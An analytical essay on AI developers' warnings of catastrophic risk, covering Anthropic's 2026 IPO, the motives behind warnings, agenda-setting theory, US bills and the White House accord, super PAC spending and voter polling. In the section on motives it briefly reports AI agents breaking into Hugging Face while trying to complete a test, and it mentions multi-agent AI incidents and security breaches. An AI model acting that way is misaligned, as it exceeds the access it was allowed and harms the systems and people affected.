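Anthropic's prospectus put catastrophic and existential risk at the top of its list of dangers, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). Investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record. The shares sold for $83 in the offering, rose above $111 when trading began, and fell back to around $97 within minutes. Huamani puts the company's value at the end of the day at $1.75 trillion.

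Investors were therefore willing to buy shares in a company that warns of extinction, but this does not show that they paid more because of the warning. Tangermann reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, which would attract buyers even without the warning. He also notes that the company was worth less than the $2 trillion people had once expected. The day after the debut, the shares fell more than 6% before the market opened. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut*, attributes this to doubts about the economics of AI.

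Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could better test Serazio's claim about investors by measuring how the price moves in the hours after each new warning, compared with the shares of other AI companies. They would have to exclude warnings that coincide with a new model or financial results. A consistent rise would support the claim, but it would not show that Anthropic issues warnings in order to raise its share price.

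### Why a bad motive does not make a warning false

Even a complete account of developers' motives would not show whether their warnings are true. A company can profit from a warning that is accurate, and people who sincerely believe a warning can be mistaken.

Several critics of the September warnings judge their sincerity separately from their truth. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of AI hype, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon was in a position to report what his colleagues think. But he argues that some of Coxon's other claims were speculative or outside his expertise, and tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Seymour also thinks the believers are sincere but wrong. He thinks a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so it can't develop a wish to survive. But a program can do great damage without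 wishing for anything, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while trying to complete a test.

Jones (2026) takes almost the opposite view in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug. He calls the warnings "criti-hype" (criticism that feeds hype) and suspects that companies make them to help a share sale or to achieve regulatory capture. Yet he considers the threat "very real", and gives the examples of rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking infrastructure. He complains that he has no idea whether to believe a company when it announces a new catastrophe.

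For someone in his position, motive matters because a warning is weaker evidence if the company would have issued it anyway. It matters less if people outside the companies support the claim. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10% or more. Academics may also like to think their field is important, and the survey measures opinion, not danger. But few of them stood to gain from Anthropic's share price, so a listener who distrusts the company can disregard its warning and still have a reason to worry.

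When only the company has the evidence, listeners cannot check its claims elsewhere. For example, an academic survey could not confirm a statement by Anthropic that its next model is too dangerous to release, or that AI is doubling the speed of its research. Listeners have to consider what Anthropic would gain from making such a claim, unless an outsider with access to the data, as METR had in 2026, has checked it.

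Motive also matters when a company proposes a remedy, because the company can be right about a danger and still recommend one that serves its own interests. Someone who accepts Amodei's account of the danger still has reason to ask who would pay for the rules he proposes, and whether rules that cost Anthropic more would work as well.

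## From public concern to action by governments

Governments decide which of the developers' proposed remedies become law, and public concern does not always lead them to act. Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are about an issue. Salience is how important people consider it relative to other issues. Policy attention is the time and priority that governments give it. Each can change without the others. In 2026, most Americans had some concern about AI and human survival, but very few voters ranked AI among their most important issues. Governments can also give a lot of attention to an issue with almost no salience, such as how much capital banks must hold.

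### Two theories of attention

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the founding study of agenda-setting in 1972. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign, and found that the voters' ranking of the issues was almost identical to a ranking by amount of news coverage. They inferred that the media influence which subjects people think about, though editors may also have been following their readers' interests. On this theory, a burst of warnings should make AI more prominent in people's minds for as long as the coverage lasts, but the theory does not predict whether governments will pass laws in response.

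The economist Anthony Downs described a longer sequence, the issue-attention cycle, in "Up and Down with Ecology", also from 1972:

1. A problem exists and may already alarm experts, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
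4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or unwilling to pay.
5. Another issue takes over, but the agencies that governments set up in the meantime carry on working.

Downs expected this cycle for problems that directly hurt only a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and soon stop being exciting. Catastrophic risk from AI meets the first two conditions, since no such catastrophe has happened and AI supports many people's savings. It meets the third less well, because films about rogue machines have been profitable for decades. If Downs is right, governments have only a short time to act after a burst of warnings, and the lasting results are mainly the institutions they create in that time.

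### What became of the response to 2023

Lawmakers began consulting AI developers almost immediately after the developers' warnings in 2023. After Altman testified that May, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a series of closed forums on AI and invited Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg to the first. Schumer's group produced a policy "roadmap" in May 2024, but Congress passed no general law on AI safety.

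President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. The White House presented the order as building on voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The order's link to developers' warnings about extinction is weaker than its link to these commitments. Bruce Reed, a Biden aide, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain had also given the president plenty to worry about.

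The best-documented link is to the summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis two weeks before he announced the summit, and quoted the extinction statement in a speech a week before the summit opened. China and the United States both signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged that AI could do "catastrophic" harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI was openly asking governments to license powerful models at the time.

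Much of this did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. That June, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, a Senate committee tried to tie federal broadband money to a ten-year halt on state AI regulation. The full Senate rejected the halt by 99 votes to 1. According to CSIS, international meetings also shifted their focus from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

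The institutions did better, as Downs would have expected. The US AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it still evaluates some developers' models. Britain's institute, now the AI Security Institute, was still testing new models in 2026, including Fable 5.

Downs's explanation of the decline, that governments lose interest because the public does, fits less well. YouGov's measure of worry about extinction did fall between 2023 and early 2025, but Biden's order ended because the presidency changed hands, in an election that was mostly about other issues.

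### Washington before the September warnings

Policy attention was already rising again by the spring of 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, dates a "remarkable shift" to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. Bullock saw the change most clearly in Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. Anthropic's announcement may therefore have influenced the government, although this is an outside lawyer's interpretation, not an official's account. If so, it influenced officials but not the public, whose expectations of AI barely changed in Annenberg's surveys.

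Developers did not all want the government to respond. In May, Trump postponed an executive order on advanced models, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) repeats a Politico report that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had opposed the order, while OpenAI supported it. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) adds that much of Trump's own movement favoured regulation. Four months after the postponement, Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. He may have changed his mind, or he may have preferred a slowdown that companies arranged among themselves.

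Congress had also begun work on AI legislation. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic only two days earlier, and Amodei's essay had not yet made the news. The September warnings may have helped these bills advance, but they cannot be why legislators started writing them.

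Attention from a committee also does not mean a law will soon follow. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### The accord of 29 September

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders to demand binding safety standards. They based the demand on "this summer’s wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and on whistleblowers. They did not cite the chief executives' support for a slowdown, which was at most four days old. The groups wanted the government to set the standards because, they wrote, AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

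By 27 September, Trump had called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News. Two days later he had lunch at the White House with the heads of the leading AI companies and signed an accord with them. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

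The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. All the steps are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Amodei told reporters that the risks were "very real" and that the way to deal with them was still under discussion.

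Rugaber and colleagues wrote that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg article, traces the pressure on Trump to a series of security breaches and says that the fears they raised led Amodei to call for stronger safeguards. In that account, the executives, like the president, were reacting to the breaches. Neither report quotes an official who credits the developers' warnings. The companies' influence on the result is clearer, since they agreed to police themselves and the president praised them for it.

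The administration's leader says the danger is not real, but the administration has acted more strictly than it talks. In June it intervened over new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. This looks like an attempt to set a deadline for one of the accord's voluntary promises.

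### Three bills, a declaration and an appeal

By 4 December, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Under each proposal, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer had released an outline of their bill on 19 November, two weeks before the draft (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is the draft's only Republican backer.

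The evidence linking MONITOR and SAFE AI to the September warnings is their timing. FRONTIER's first version came before those warnings and its revision after them. The election of 3 November is at least as good an explanation for the activity that followed, because sponsors knew that a new Congress would sit in January, when any bill that had not passed would lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Developers' involvement is documented, as it was with the White House accord. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign,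 so the declaration leaves out the two governments and several of the companies that matter most.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Altman had spoken to the Security Council exactly two months earlier, which suggests a link but does not establish one.

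### What the companies asked for

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that advanced models needed regulation and independent testing before release. ABC News reported that OpenAI's representatives added that the companies would need independent auditors if the government would not regulate. The next table pairs each remedy with the developer's request it most resembles. The bill details come from Hashim and colleagues.

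| Remedy | Distinctive feature | Closest request from a developer |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies hire their own auditors | OpenAI's fallback if the government does not regulate |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Altman's preference for a light touch in 2025 |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 |
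| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators work inside companies; developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against other people; the government can limit how fast capabilities grow | Amodei's call to slow down, which relied on cooperation between companies |

A provision may resemble a developer's request without having been caused by it. Legislators could have taken licensing from the rules for medicines, and evaluators inside companies are much like the resident inspectors assigned to American nuclear plants after Three Mile Island. The table does show that "testing" covers very different burdens. All four remedies give a developer that asks for independent tests something close to its request, but the developer could ignore the accord at little legal risk, while under the MONITOR Act it could lose a product.

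An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to keep the company happy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for regulation, notes that there are only about five frontier developers. The government could therefore test their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. But the testing requirement would then depend on CAISI having enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The institute also argues that liability for severe harm is what would give the other obligations consequences. Of the three proposals, SAFE AI goes furthest on liability, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

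Developers have had less success in limiting state laws. The Great American AI Act, an early draft, would have overridden many of them, and Bullock judged that this made an otherwise good bill do more harm than good. The July version of FRONTIER was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, which liked the bill, it would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. By December none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws, a defeat for the part of the industry that had spent the most on the subject. Hashim and colleagues call the change "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable".

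### Money on both sides

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups linked to the industry before the 2026 midterms. The donors disagreed with each other, although the center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, presents the sum as one industry's attempt to buy influence. The total includes gifts from Anthropic as well as from Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and some of the money funded opposing sides in the same race.

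Leading the Future, the larger network, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, with Brockman among its supporters (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Its super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). On the other side, Public First supports candidates who favour safety rules. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to its advocacy arm in February 2026.

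The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to *The Intercept*'s October analysis of their campaign finance records, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Of this, $21.3 million, or 42%, went on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in the New York legislature. He was running for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He has an interest in believing this, but agenda-setting research makes the claim plausible, since voters also learn what a campaign is about from attack advertisements.

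The networks spent more cautiously in the autumn. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million. It had also routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

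Some of the advertisements avoided the subject of AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". If the groups had expected voters to reward support for AI, they would have had less reason to talk about MAGA.

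Brockman's position makes OpenAI's intentions hard to judge. Within about a year, he backed Leading the Future, a network that fights state AI rules, and signed an accord whose text foresees federal ones, while Altman asked for regulation. A person can consistently want one national law instead of fifty state ones. But a legislator who hears Altman's warning and sees Leading the Future's advertisements has good reason to wait and see which laws OpenAI will support.

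Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. Public First, which is not a neutral judge, called the result a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, so many Republicans lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

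### AI in the November elections

Surveys of voters seem to disagree about how much AI mattered.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AP Voter Poll: most important issue facing the country | The economy, about 4 in 10; the state of democracy, about 3 in 10 |
| Cygnal: what drove people's votes | AI, 1%, the lowest of the options |
| CBS News exit polls: data centres as a factor | A major factor for over half of voters |
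| Local ballot measures on data centres | Opponents of development won 40 of 41 |

The results differ mostly because pollsters asked different kinds of questions. In the AP survey, reported in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), two issues accounted for about 70% of answers, leaving about 30% for all others, including health care, immigration and AI. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, also asked voters to weigh issues against one another. In the exit polls, however, voters could call data centres a major factor and say the same of several other subjects. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) accordingly describes data centres as important to voters but not the most crucial issue.

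An issue can also matter a lot to voters in one place but little to voters nationally. People whose town may get a data centre can vote on that question alone, and Mills reports that voters approved 27 local measures against development and rejected 13 in favour of it. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. As election day approached, two governors from opposite parties grew more sceptical of data centres: Greg Abbott in Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania, who won.

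People objected to data centres because of electricity bills, water use and the look of the buildings, rather than the risk of human extinction. Persily thought that wider anxieties about AI, which executives' warnings about jobs and other risks had strengthened, also affected how people saw data centres. The polls are consistent with this view. Quinnipiac found that 72% would oppose a data centre in their community in September, up from 65% in March. The margin of error for that difference is about 4.8 points, so the rise is probably real, but the same pollster found no clear change in whether people expected AI to do more harm than good. Electricity prices had also been rising, and people could blame data centres for them without having heard Amodei's warnings.

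If Persily is right, the warnings turned voters against data centers, which the companies cannot have wanted. Voters who are afraid of AI can vote against a data center, even though they have no vote on the training of the model in San Francisco that it would run.

### Whether governments need a frightened public

Support for safety rules does not depend on fearing a catastrophe, though campaigners and developers often seem to assume that governments will act on catastrophic risk only once the public has that fear. In Quinnipiac's September poll, Claims Journal reports, 91% thought it important for the country to have guardrails on AI, while 73% were concerned about AI and human survival. Only 9% did not call guardrails important, so at least two thirds of the 27% who expressed no concern about survival still considered them important.

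*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults by the polling firm Bryson Gillette that the Future of Life Institute published, points the same way. Among people who knew most about what AI can already do, 79% thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. Yet those who knew least supported "heavily regulated development" more than any other approach. Their answers deserve some caution, because 39% of them also supported unrestricted development, so some were probably agreeing with whatever they read. Engagious' focus groups are a useful check, because participants backed specific safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

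Both bursts suggest that public fear is not enough to make governments act either. Most Americans already saw AI as a possible threat to civilisation in May 2023, but Congress passed nothing. In the spring of 2026, officials changed course after a demonstration of hacking, though public fear had not visibly changed. They had a specific danger to address, evidence that security experts could check and an agency that already tested models.

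Politicians can ignore wide support for rules at little risk if hardly anyone votes on the issue. Cygnal's respondents put AI last among their reasons for voting, but when the firm asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, they placed AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers. Support is also less firm when people have to give something up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation and 69% agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China, but the pollsters did not ask them to choose between safety and staying ahead. Trump's case against a slowdown centres on that choice.
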